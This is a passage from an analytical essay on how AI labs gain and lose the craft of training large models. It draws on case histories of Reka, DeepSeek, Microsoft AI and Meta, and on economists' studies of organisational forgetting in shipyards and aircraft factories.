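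Before restarting, the SmolLM3 team repeated the comparison and found that the split and unsplit versions now matched. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with SmolLM2's design and data. It beat the original SmolLM2, and the corrected SmolLM3 beat both, as they had expected. The team had found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the weak results.

Continuing the run would have saved the first trillion tokens of training, but the faulty start affected half the parameters, and the model seemed to be plateauing at about the same level as SmolLM2. The team expected a model no better than the old one for almost twice the training compute, so it started again. The reset and debugging used 46,080 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the project's total.

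The team had run more than 100 ablations without finding this bug. The trials at 3 billion parameters also used tensor parallelism, so the baseline and the candidate both had the bug, and comparing them could not reveal it. A scaling ladder has the same weakness, because efficiency gain measures only the difference from a baseline. The loss curve didn't reveal the bug either, and the team could not compare it directly with SmolLM2's because the two models used different tokenizers. The team found the bug by comparing against an older model from before the bug, which had saved checkpoints and test results from the middle of its training.

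Microsoft AI has an automatic check that would catch some bugs of this kind. It keeps a set of reference models and, when the software changes, checks that their losses, gradients and parameters exactly match earlier records. This would expose an accidental change to the seeds, but not a mistake that was already in the software when the engineers made the first record. For our idle lab, the intermediate checkpoints of its last good run could be more useful than the final model, if somebody still knew what progress to expect.

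### Taste or a ladder

Researchers use the word "taste" for the ability to guess which ideas will work and which experiments are worth running. It matters because even ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations, far more than a team has the time and compute to test. Changing one thing at a time takes only about ten trials, but it can miss choices that work only together. For example, Kimi K2's optimiser made attention scores explode until Moonshot paired it with QK-Clip, and a team that had tested the optimiser alone might have rejected it.

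Tay describes relying on taste at Reka in *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*. Large companies, he writes, move from models with 1 billion parameters to 8, 64 and 300 billion, keeping what works best at each stage. Reka lacked the computing power for that, so its researchers changed many variables at once, relying on instinct. They needed only a very small number of short trials to arrive at Reka Flash, with 21 billion parameters, and a model with 7 billion. Tay argues that a strong prior (well-founded expectations from earlier work) had greatly reduced the number of options they needed to test.

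Such a prior has to be very good. If a researcher makes ten independent choices and gets each one right 90% of the time, all ten will be right in about 35% of runs. At 70% per choice, that falls to about 3%. Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame* quotes Jason Wei, a frequent co-author of Tay's, making a similar point. Wei said that success is unlikely because one bad setting can ruin such a run, but that he had several times seen someone at OpenAI succeed on the first or second try. He couldn't explain how they did it and guessed that it came from long experience of running experiments.

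Microsoft AI comes closest to the opposite view, that systematic ladders make taste unnecessary. One of its stated principles is that "scientific rigor avoids shortcuts", and it wants to be able to test every decision with data. There is good evidence that experiments can correct expert expectations. Microsoft AI trained its final model with dropout, randomly switching off 15% of certain values. The company knows of no other lab that uses this much dropout as standard practice, but it helped in the ladder experiments. Researchers who trusted convention would probably not have used it. Hugging Face's trials likewise overturned published advice to include 25% code.

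But a ladder can only rank the ideas that a person or AI agent puts into it. People at Microsoft AI decided that coding should count for half the target score, and chose 512 experts even though 1,024 had the higher gain. Ladders also use a lot of compute. Hugging Face used 115,200 GPU-hours on ablations for SmolLM3, equal to 42% of the main run, and still missed the seed bug. A team with less compute has to decide which trials to leave out.

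Reka's results are evidence that a few experienced people can skip much of this testing. According to Latent Space, fewer than five people worked on pre-training, and the company's largest model entered a public chatbot leaderboard in seventh place. But the results don't show that judgment works better than testing, because Reka never trained a comparison model by the slower method. Teams that skipped the tests and failed are also less likely to write about it.

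Tay's account in the interview suggests that he didn't work by instinct alone. Reka ran trials with 4-billion-parameter models to reduce the risk, and a wildly unstable loss at that size was a clear warning. He was more confident that the team could improve a model after seeing the first human ratings, perhaps in five more attempts, than that any particular model would turn out well. Much of his sense of what would work also came from systematic tests at Google, where he and his colleagues had compared many proposed changes to the transformer, the standard design for language models. Most made little difference, and he remembered which one did.

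Much of Tay's taste consisted of ablation results he remembered from experiments that Google had paid for. Reka benefited from them without repeating the experiments. No published experiment compares an experienced team that has few trials with a newer team that has a full ladder, so nobody can say how much computing power such memory replaces. If a lab stopped training, notes on every failed idea and the sizes at which the team tested it would preserve part of this memory, but they would help less with an idea that nobody there had tried.

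## What the records of new labs show

New labs offer a rough test of how much unwritten knowledge matters. They all start with the same public papers and software, but only some have people who have trained large models before. If that experience is hard to replace, a lab without it should take much longer to catch up, however much money it has.

The table below shows how long each lab took to release its first competitive model, meaning one close to the leaders in public rankings or standard tests. Deciding which model counts takes some judgement. The entries for xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the phone maker Xiaomi rest mostly on the companies' own announcements. The chips are all NVIDIA GPUs, from the A100 (the oldest) to the GB200 (the newest). The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections that NVIDIA sold in China.

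| Lab | Start of work | First competitive model | Standing at release | Chips | Experience of its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reka | Spring 2023 | Reka Core, April 2024 (about 12 months) | Seventh on a public leaderboard | 500 A100s until December 2023, then leased H100s | Chief scientist co-led part of Google's PaLM 2; some co-founders came from DeepMind |
| DeepSeek | Mid-2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 (about 17 months) | Close to GPT-4o, then seven months old, in the company's own tests | 2,048 H800s | Little at leading foreign labs, but its parent, a hedge fund, had built GPU clusters |
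| xAI | Mid-2023 | Grok 3, February 2025 (about 19 months) | Near the top of public rankings | More than 100,000 | Founders came from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI |
| Moonshot AI | Spring 2023 | Kimi K2, July 2025 (about 28 months) | Among the best open models | Not disclosed | Founder had co-written well-known papers on language models |
| Xiaomi | 2023 | MiMo-V2-Flash, December 2025 (about 32 months) | Among the stronger open models | Not disclosed | A former DeepSeek researcher joined in 2025 |
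| Microsoft AI | March 2024 | MAI-Thinking-1, 2026 (at least 24 months) | Level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in human ratings, slightly behind Opus 4.6 | 8,192 GB200s | Leaders came from DeepMind and the start-up Inflection |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Established lab | None: Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025 | Middling | Tens of thousands | Had trained three earlier generations of Llama |
| Meta, rebuilt team | Mid-2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 (about 9 months) | Fourth on an independent index | Not disclosed | Existing staff and new hires |

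Neither the number of chips nor the staff's experience alone explains these times. *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that xAI trained Grok on more than 100,000 chips. If that figure is right, DeepSeek took slightly less time than xAI with about a fiftieth of the chips. Microsoft AI took twice as long as Reka, despite having far more money and many experienced people. The table also leaves out labs that gave up without releasing anything, and missing knowledge may have hurt those labs most.

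### Reka waits for its chips

A new lab can spend much of its first year waiting for computing power, as Reka did. Yi Tay left Google around the end of March 2023, and Reka announced $58 million in funding that June. Tay told Latent Space that most of the computing power Reka had ordered arrived only in December, about eight months after he left Google, because H100s were in short supply. Reka had already committed to the order, so for a long time it had only 500 A100s. It released Reka Flash in February 2024 and Reka Core, its largest and best model, in April, only four months after the main delivery.

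Servers also arrived gradually. Tay gave the rough example of a customer who orders 1,000 GPUs, gets 500 on the agreed date, and then gets a few more servers every few weeks. New servers were usually the least reliable, and if one bad server stopped a job and the customer asked for a refund, the supplier would think of paying for that server alone. Tay also recalled that saving a model with 20 billion parameters could take about half an hour on slow storage. If such a cluster failed every 12 hours, saving and repeating lost work would together take up 29% of the run according to Young's formula, even with the best interval between saves.

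The team's experience carried over unevenly. Tay brought his judgement about models to Reka, but he left behind much of the software that had made it easy to apply. In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, he writes that he had to give up the Google software he knew best because it had little support outside the company and was hard for colleagues who had never worked there to use. Reka chose PyTorch instead, and he spent his first months struggling with ordinary tools that most engineers outside Google use every day. With one unfamiliar piece of software, he had to write a converter to change how a model was split across chips, which had been automatic at Google.

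Tay says Reka matched Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 in less than a year. Latent Space made a stronger claim, calling Reka Core the only GPT-4-class model from outside the big labs. By that generous measure, Reka was about 13 months behind OpenAI, which released GPT-4 in March 2023. Reka did this with 20 employees, while OpenAI had about 600 at the time of GPT-4.

This is good evidence that a few veterans can turn chips into a strong model within months. It is much weaker evidence that beginners could not, because no team of beginners had the same chips at the same time. Waiting for chips also delayed the team by less than the full eight months, since it was already building software and training models on the hardware it had.

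### Microsoft had OpenAI's code

Microsoft AI began in March 2024, when Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, joined Microsoft to run its consumer AI business. He brought Karén Simonyan and other researchers from Inflection, the chatbot start-up he had founded. Inflection had "fizzled", according to Semafor's *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024). The company's failure is weak evidence of how skilled its researchers were, since a lab can train a good model and still find too few customers.

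Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI limited what the new team could train. It barred Microsoft from pursuing its own artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person at most mental tasks, and capped the computation Microsoft could put into a model. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of that size.

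Microsoft's strategy also held the team back. Windows Central's *OpenAI may have just handed Microsoft the keys to the AI kingdom* reports that early in 2025 Suleyman planned to stay three to six months behind OpenAI with cheaper models, as "a very tight second". Microsoft could already use OpenAI's models, so it had little reason to spend billions duplicating them. Under those conditions, even a team that knew everything OpenAI knew would probably not have produced a frontier model.

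But unlike other entrants, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's software through its investment. Semafor's sources said that Suleyman had been studying the secret algorithms behind models such as GPT-4. Some Microsoft engineers already understood those algorithms well because they had helped build the computers that trained the models. If code were enough to reproduce a model, Microsoft should have been very well placed to do it.

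Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman quickly ran into trouble when he tried to replicate OpenAI's models, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises reporting by The Information. The Information's *Microsoft’s AI Guru Wants Independence From OpenAI* describes a video call in the autumn of 2024 about o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. Suleyman wanted OpenAI's staff to explain how o1 worked, and he was annoyed that they had not supplied documentation of how they had trained it to reason this way.

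The episode resembles Collins's account of the laser builders, some of whom answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. It suggests that even skilled people with privileged access to a rival's technology wanted an explanation from those who had built it. But the missing material was partly documentation, codified knowledge that OpenAI chose not to hand over. According to Semafor's sources, Microsoft had access to products that OpenAI had launched but not to its secret research. Secrecy could therefore explain the whole difficulty, even if OpenAI's staff could have put everything they knew into words.

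Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research still complicate any explanation of Microsoft's later success. The companies' October 2025 agreement, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, defines this research as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". Microsoft keeps the rights until a panel of experts confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first. How much Microsoft AI has learned from those methods is not public.

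### Five generations to one reasoning model

Microsoft AI released its first large language model for public testing, MAI-1-preview, in August 2025. The company says in *Two in-house models in support of our mission* that it trained the model on about 15,000 H100s. *Microsoft trained MAI-1 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the model placed 13th on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. Suleyman told Albergotti that some techniques for making the most of those chips came from the open-source community. He described the craft of training as choosing the right data and not wasting computation on text that teaches the model little.

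By November the contract had changed and Microsoft had announced a team to pursue what it called superintelligence. Goldman and Kahn report that the company had also hired researchers from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman still expected Microsoft to take several years to get fully onto the path of frontier research.

According to the technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI developed the 2026 model's design over five major generations and made more than twenty software and infrastructure improvements in the process. The early prototypes ran on H100s, and later versions ran on GB200s.

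| Generation | Active and total parameters | Layers | Experts used for each token | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Early prototype on H100s |
| v2 | 23 billion of 600 billion | 54 | 4 of 192 | First large run on GB200s, with 4,096 chips |
| v3 | 23 billion of 600 billion | 54 | 4 of 192 | No limit on how many tokens an expert can accept |
| v4 | 23 billion of 611 billion | 66 | 8 of 512 | More layers and many more, smaller experts |
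| v5 | 35 billion of 1 trillion | 78 | 8 of 512 | Larger model, on 8,192 chips |

The change in v3 shows why the generations had to come in sequence. In v2, an expert could take at most twice its equal share of tokens, and the model dropped the rest. The engineers found that experiments on how to balance the experts could give different results with such a limit than without one, even when few tokens were dropped. They therefore had to check their conclusions from v2 before relying on them in v3, and they could not have learned in advance from any paper which ones would still hold.

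The engineers also had to recover MFU after each redesign. Version 2 began at only 18%, and profiling showed that the lost speed was mainly due to communication between chips, the overhead of determinism, and routing tokens to experts. This repeated work looks much more like accumulated practice than like following a recipe that someone could have bought.

Microsoft AI trained the model without distillation from other companies' models. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which passes on some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating the work that produced them. The company also kept text written by language models out of pre-training as far as it could. It says that distilled ability is faster to acquire but harder to steer and build on. Because of that speed, a lab that distils may look as though it has mastered more of the craft than it has.

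Microsoft AI trained its model without distillation, but it drew on other organizations' designs and software. The attention layout follows Google's Gemma 3, a method of compressing data before it reaches the experts comes from NVIDIA, and the tokenizer is OpenAI's. For reinforcement learning, the company adapted SGLang, a public program for running models, and used DeepSeek's software for spreading work across experts. It also used a small Qwen model to find near-duplicate documents in its training data. Microsoft AI did not have to invent these parts, but it had to learn how to make them work together on its own machines.

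The final model came close to the leading commercial models of its time in ordinary conversation. Professional raters compared answers to 1,276 English tasks, some from expert writers and some from filtered logs of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. They preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-sized model, in 49% of comparisons and preferred Sonnet in 45%. Against Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's larger model, they preferred MAI-Thinking-1 in 43% and Opus in 52%. On a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, the average preference was 0.07 ± 0.06 for MAI-Thinking-1 over Sonnet and 0.07 ± 0.06 for Opus over MAI-Thinking-1.

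These differences are small, and the win over Sonnet came from style and brevity. Raters found the two models about equal on factual accuracy, completeness and following instructions. None of the tasks needed a coding environment or outside tools, where the model was weakest. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of working through a command line, it scored 46.0%, compared with 59.1% for Sonnet 4.6 and 75.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Microsoft AI says it had not trained the model in that kind of environment. On SWE-Bench Pro, the model scored 52.8%, close to Opus 4.6's 53.4% but behind Kimi K2.6's 58.6%. The other companies' figures come from their own reports, so the test conditions may differ.

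Comparisons of models before reinforcement learning give similar results. Microsoft AI measured bits per byte on four private sets of text. Its base model beat Kimi K2 on all four, but DeepSeek-V4's larger model beat both. The comparison probably favours Microsoft AI's model somewhat, because one set was the company's own training software and the company had used the same kind of test to choose its data mixture. It still suggests that within about two years the team had learned to pre-train at the level of the best open labs.

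### Meta starts again

Meta had ample chips and experience when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. It had trained three earlier generations of Llama and published detailed reports on them, and its engineers have kept a single job running on as many as 98,000 GPUs. Yet Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the Llama family's reception among users and in independent rankings as middling. Critics also alleged that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions, a claim that an AI executive who has since left the company called "simply not true" (Fortune, 2026).

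In response, Meta spent $14.3 billion in 2025 on a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and made Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, its first chief AI officer. That June it put its AI work under the name Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then rebuilt the team from scratch, and Fortune described the effect on staff as whiplash.

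The new lab released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. *Life After Llama* reports that the model ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests. Meta says it had spent nine months rebuilding its pre-training software and methods, changing the model's architecture, the optimiser and the selection of data. It claims the new recipe matches the capability of Llama 4 Maverick, a model from the previous year, with less than a tenth of the computation.

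In Microsoft AI's terms, that would be an efficiency gain of more than 10. Meta estimated it by extrapolating from small models, and the same kind of extrapolation misled Microsoft AI about its data mixture. Outsiders cannot check the claim because Meta has not disclosed the model's size, design, data or methods. Any competent lab would also have made some of the gain by reading other labs' papers that year, including the detailed recipes that DeepSeek and Moonshot published throughout.

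Meta also says that its reinforcement learning now gives "smooth, predictable gains", and Fortune (2026) quotes the company's description of Muse Spark as a step on a deliberate "scaling ladder". These statements imply that the earlier process was less orderly, though they come from a company with a new model to promote. The list of rebuilt parts gives some idea of where Llama 4 may have gone wrong, but it isn't conclusive because a new team often replaces things that were working.

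Llama 4's disappointing results show that recent practice does not guarantee a good model. If unwritten knowledge simply accumulated with every run, Meta should have been better placed for Llama 4 than for any earlier model. Perhaps the wrong people had the knowledge, or managers overruled them, or what they had learned from Llama 3 did not suit the new design. Llama 4 was Meta's first mixture-of-experts Llama, so some of the old lessons no longer applied.

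### Which explanations the cases can separate

Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 show that a model's quality depends on more than computing power. Meta had many times more of it than DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's model was the one that impressed the industry. DeepSeek's success also suggests that people who haven't worked at the leading American labs can train a strong model. Its staff came largely from Chinese universities and needed about a year and a half to produce one. However, DeepSeek's parent company had spent years running large GPU clusters, which Tay found the hardest part of the work at Reka.

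Distillation makes it harder to judge how much DeepSeek had learned for itself. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. If so, some of DeepSeek's apparent skill came from OpenAI. Microsoft AI's account shows that a team can reach roughly the level of Sonnet 4.6 without training on other models' answers, but it doesn't show how many months distillation would have saved.

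No case separates the effect of hired experience from that of published recipes, because every successful lab had both to some degree. Microsoft AI hired from five rivals while borrowing designs from Google, NVIDIA and DeepSeek. Meta hired new leaders, reorganised and rebuilt its software, all while having another year of public research to draw on. Nobody has published a fair test, which would need to compare two labs that started at the same time with similar chips and data but different amounts of experience.

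The effects of management and strategy are just as hard to isolate. Microsoft AI spent its first year and a half under a contract that capped the size of its models, so we can infer almost nothing from its two years about how quickly it could have moved. Its reversed data ranking and repeated losses of MFU are better evidence, because those problems arose inside the training work and used up experiments and engineering time that a different contract would not have saved.

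Labs that started in different years are also hard to compare because later ones had more public knowledge to draw on and higher standards to meet. Reka started in 2023, when there were few detailed accounts of large training runs. A lab that started in 2025 could read Moonshot's report on QK-Clip, download DeepSeek's models and adapt software that others had already used and debugged. Muse Spark's nine months may therefore reflect better public knowledge as much as better staff. Standards rose over the same period, and a model that would have led in 2024 was unremarkable by 2026.

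Several well-funded teams went from a new start to a competitive model in one to three years, and they spent much of that time waiting for chips, complying with contracts or building software. These cases are hard to reconcile with a claim that the craft takes a decade to acquire. They fit better with the view that a team that includes experienced people needs months of learning. They give hardly any guidance about teams without such people, since almost every lab in the table had somebody who had done related work.

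Meta is probably the closest comparison to our idle lab, because it kept its company, chips and much of its staff while it replaced its methods. But Meta had never stopped training models, so its engineers were still in practice when the rebuild began. It could also hire people who had been running frontier models at other labs the month before. If every lab had stopped at once, Meta could not have hired anyone with such recent experience.

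### What labs pay for, and what they sue over

Labs behave as if people carry valuable knowledge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That is a rival's account, but bonuses that large can make sense. If a company spends $10 billion on training computation, a researcher whose choices make that computation 1% more productive saves the company $100 million.

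A researcher's tacit judgement might explain their high pay, but there are other possible explanations. A new employee may know which of a rival's experiments failed, which is easy to write down. A famous researcher may attract other recruits. A company may also pay partly to keep someone from a competitor, or to save three months in a market where being late is expensive. Meta's $14.3 billion is an even poorer measure of the value of tacit judgement, because it bought a large share of a data business along with Wang's services.

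The way labs hire is a little more informative than the price. Microsoft took on much of Inflection's team together, and Reka's founders had worked with one another across Google Brain and DeepMind. Labs that hire groups may believe that colleagues share useful knowledge that would be worth less if they split up, which would fit Collins's idea of collective knowledge. They may also have a simpler motive, since people who already work well together become productive sooner.

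Lawsuits mostly concern files and code rather than unwritten knowledge. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer and then OpenAI, alleging that departing employees had taken confidential files, including source code. OpenAI denied the claims. Courts can examine copied files, but they have little power over what an engineer remembers, such as how a healthy training run looks. California, where many of these labs operate, also refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. The suits therefore show that labs value their code and documents, or want to discourage staff from leaving, but they provide little evidence about unwritten skills.

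Secrets also lose value as methods change. In 2024 Semafor reported, based on conversations with people at OpenAI, that the company was not very worried about Suleyman studying its technology, because whatever Microsoft saw would soon be obsolete. A general feel for experiments should stay useful longer than knowledge of a particular algorithm, which may be why labs kept bidding for people whose specific secrets would soon be out of date.

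### The lag of open models

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, estimates that the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Anyone can download an open model, whereas companies keep closed models on their own servers. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it.

This figure reflects everything that affects a release, so it doesn't isolate the time know-how takes to spread, although people sometimes read it that way. It does rule out some extreme views. If the know-how took years to acquire, it would be hard to explain so short a lag among labs that mostly began in 2023 or later.

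The choice of release date can change the measured lag. Suppose a closed lab finishes a model in November, tests it for two months and releases it in January, while an open lab finishes an equal model in April and releases it in May. The lag between releases is four months, but the open lab learned to build such a model five months after the closed lab did. If the closed lab had waited until March, the measured lag would have been two months, with no change in what either lab knew.

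Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which American export controls prevent from buying NVIDIA's best chips. Some of their lag must come from having less computing power, so they may be less than four months behind in skill. Distillation makes the gap in skill look smaller than it is, because an open lab that trains on a closed model's answers can match its scores while knowing less about how to produce them. Open labs may also tune their models for the tests used in the comparison.

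The estimate also describes labs that have kept working. Their engineers train new models every few months, read one another's reports and see each closed model soon after its release. An idle lab could not assume it would catch up in four months.

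## How quickly other industries forget

Nobody has published figures from a frontier lab that stopped training for a year and then resumed. The nearest measurements come from shipyards and aircraft factories, which record the hours of labour their products take. If a factory builds less for a while and then needs more hours per unit than before, the increase gives some idea of how much knowledge it has lost.

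### A stock of experience that shrinks

Manufacturers usually need less labour per unit as they build more of a product. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), traces the standard formula to T. P. Wright, whose 1936 study of aircraft led engineers to expect a 20% fall in labour each time the total number built doubled:

labour per unit = a × K^(−b)

Here K is the number built so far, a is the labour the first unit takes, and b sets how fast labour falls. A 20% fall per doubling means b = 0.322, because 2^(−0.322) is 0.8. If the first plane takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800 and the fourth 640.

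This formula gives a plane built ten years ago as much weight as one built last month, even if most of the people who built it have left. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, changed the definition of K so that old experience fades:

K(t) = r × K(t−1) + q(t−1)

K(t) is now the stock of experience at the start of month t, q is the number of units built in a month, and r is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. Knowledge depreciation is 1 − r. Suppose a factory has a stock of 100 and r is 0.96. It starts the next month with 101 if it builds five units this month, and with 96 if it builds none.

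At a steady output of q units a month, the stock of experience levels off at q/(1 − r), where each month's production just replaces the experience lost. With five units a month, that is 125 for r = 0.96 but only 20 for r = 0.75. After a break, once output returns to its old rate, the shortfall in experience is multiplied by r each month, so it halves in 17 months if r is 0.96 and in less than two and a half if r is 0.75. In this model, an organisation that forgets quickly also recovers quickly, which people tend to overlook when they cite a high rate of forgetting as evidence of a long rebuild.

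### Two answers from the same ships

During the Second World War, 16 American yards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships, a standard type of cargo vessel, in four years (Thompson, 1999, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*). Because the yards built the same design at different rates, researchers can compare yards that had built many ships recently with yards that had built most of theirs earlier.

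Argote, Beckman and Epple used monthly records from the shipyards to estimate learning and forgetting together. They found that yards retained about 75% of their experience each month, which would leave only 3% after a year without production. Yards that opened later started out more productive than the early ones had, so some knowledge had reached them from elsewhere. But once a yard was running, it seemed to learn little from the others.

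Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used original records from the National Archives and estimated much less forgetting than earlier studies had, an amount that "may well be zero". He allowed for changes in what the yards were building, tried other forms of the learning curve, and examined the link between forgetting and labour turnover.

Changes in what a yard builds can easily look like forgetting. Suppose a yard builds two Liberty ships a month, using 500,000 hours of labour on each, then replaces one of them with a more complicated vessel that takes 700,000 hours. An analyst who divides total hours by the number of ships will see labour rise 20%, to 600,000 hours per ship, though nobody has forgotten anything. If forgetting were the cause, the formula would imply that the yard had lost 43% of its experience, since 0.57^(−0.322) is about 1.2. Because the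 exponent b is small, a modest error in the labour figures causes a large error in the estimated loss.

Estimates of forgetting also depend on the assumed shape of the learning curve. At some point a yard may have little left to learn, and its hours stop falling. A formula in which learning never runs out can fit that plateau only if the yard forgets as fast as it learns. Steady production makes the two explanations especially hard to separate. In Benkard's example, a 20% learning rate with no forgetting fits the data as well as a 25% rate with 5% forgetting.

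Labour hours can also fall for reasons other than growing knowledge. In the published version of his earlier paper, Thompson (2001) found that estimates of learning changed when he included new figures on investment in the yards' equipment. The yards also achieved part of the apparent gain by building worse ships. Because the formula's b and r are estimated from the same data, an error in one can distort the other.

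Thompson's result deserves more weight than the earlier one because he had better records and could check for an obvious source of error. It doesn't prove that the yards forgot nothing. But a closer look at the data did not support the earlier estimate, so the Liberty ships are poor evidence that an organisation loses nearly all its know-how in a year.

### The airliner that got harder to build

The strongest factory evidence for forgetting comes from the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, and Benkard obtained the direct labour hours for each of the first 238. Output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year as demand for air travel rose and fell, and this variation makes forgetting easier to detect than in steady wartime production.

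The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of labour, about a sixth of what the first had needed. Labour per plane then began to rise, reaching a second peak at plane 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980, when production was growing again after a slump. The ordinary learning curve fitted the first 112 planes well, with labour per plane falling 30% each time cumulative output doubled, but it fitted the full series badly.

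Benkard checked several other explanations for the rise in labour per plane. A strike in late 1977 came when production was already low, and labour per plane peaked more than two years later. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll during the slump, labour per plane would have peaked when output was lowest, but it peaked when output was high. A new version of the plane, with a shorter fuselage, explained part of the increase. The first one needed about 25% more labour than the older version would have, because only about 70% of the experience carried over. But the new version kept needing more labour for about two years after its introduction, which a one-off setback would not explain.

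The model fit the whole series closely when it included forgetting and partial carry-over. Estimated monthly retention was 0.960, with a standard error of 0.003, so 61% of the experience at the start of a year would remain at the end. The exponent b was 0.63, about twice the traditional value.

Much of this loss may not have come from workers forgetting what they knew. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often couldn't rehire them when orders recovered. Its union agreement also let senior employees claim vacancies or displace junior colleagues, and a single opening could move as many as ten people into different jobs. Even a worker who stayed might therefore have to learn a new task while someone else learned the old one. The data don't distinguish the effects of these moves from individual forgetting. An idle AI lab that keeps its engineers but assigns them to other work may have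 a similar problem.

Other researchers doubt that the lesson applies to aircraft factories in general. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski on whether forgetting or other disruptions raised costs. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed costs for McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 airliner in the 1980s, so they knew what happened on an assembly line when production slowed. The research suggested that forgetting matters less than the Lockheed study implied.

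### What twelve idle months would cost

The three main estimates imply very different losses for a factory that stops completely for a year. After n idle months, experience falls to r^n of its old level and labour for the next unit rises by a factor of r^(−bn). The last column uses the traditional exponent, b = 0.322, for every study.

| Study | Monthly retention, r | Experience left after 12 months | Labour for the next unit |
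|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple, Liberty ships | About 0.75 | 3% | About three times as much |
| Benkard, L-1011 | 0.96 | 61% | 17% more |
| Thompson, Liberty ships | Possibly 1 | Possibly all of it | Possibly no increase |

The 17% figure is too low for the Lockheed evidence because it combines Benkard's retention rate with somebody else's learning curve. Under his main estimate, which has a learning exponent of 0.63, a one-year break would raise labour by 36% and a two-year break by 85%. Benkard also reports versions of the model with slightly different assumptions, in which retention ranges from 0.946 to 0.960 and the exponent from 0.63 to 0.72. Using the retention rate and exponent from the same version each time, a one-year break would raise labour by 36% to 62%.

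At the lower retention of 0.75, the formula gives implausible results for long breaks. A yard that started with a stock of 100 would have 0.1 left after two years, less than the 1 it had when it built its first ship. Its next ship would take about twice as much labour as its first. The model leaves out the plans, tools and experienced workers that would remain, so it can at best describe short breaks or slow forgetting.

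None of these studies measured a complete stop. The L-1011's worst year still produced four planes, and the yards were working through a war. A complete stop could do more damage than the formula predicts, since even a slow production line keeps some people in practice. It might also do less, because a planned stop gives managers time to prepare. Benkard mentions that Lockheed moved production of its P-3 patrol aircraft twice. The move during a production run was a disaster, while the move between two runs had minimal effects. That is only an anecdote, but it suggests that how a company interrupts its work can matter as much as the interruption itself.

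### Estimating the cost of a production break

Defence buyers needed to know what a contractor should charge for the first unit after a gap in orders, even though economists had not settled the rate of forgetting. George Anderlohr, an industrial engineer who worked on American defence contracts, proposed a method in *What Production Breaks Cost* (1969) that estimators still use. The method divides what a factory has learned into five parts.

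Workers lose skill while they are away, and some never come back. Supervisors forget too, though a company is more likely to keep them. Continuity is how the line is arranged, including where each worker's parts and tools sit and how evenly work flows between stations. Methods are the written instructions, which usually survive if they were filed properly. Tooling can wear out, go missing or end up on another job.

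The estimator gives each part a weight, judges how much of it the factory has lost, and adds up the weighted losses. In an example with invented scores, the total loss is 35%.

| Part | Weight | Share lost | Contribution to total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Supervisors | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Continuity | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Methods | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Tooling | 15% | 20% | 3% |

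To convert that percentage into hours, suppose the first unit took 1,000 hours and the factory stopped after the hundredth, which took 227. The time per unit had fallen by 773 hours. If the factory loses 35% of that saving, the next unit takes about 271 hours more than the hundredth, or 498 in all. The ninth unit took about that long, so the factory goes back to that point on the learning curve and works its way down again.

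A 35% loss in Anderlohr's method is far more serious than a 35% loss in the economists' model. Anderlohr applies the percentage to the hours saved, and labour in the example more than doubles. The economists apply it to the stock of experience, where a 35% loss would raise labour by only 15%. By their measure, the factory in the example has lost about 91% of its stock. Using a percentage from one method in the other can therefore cause a large error.

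The scores depend on judgement, and a contractor negotiating a price has a reason to exaggerate them. But the method requires an estimator to explain where the loss comes from, which a single value of r doesn't show. A buyer who sees that workers account for 15 of the 35 points may decide that paying to keep them is cheaper than training replacements. An estimator could score an AI lab in the same five parts, with training software in place of jigs and machine tools.

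### A submarine yard after a gap in design

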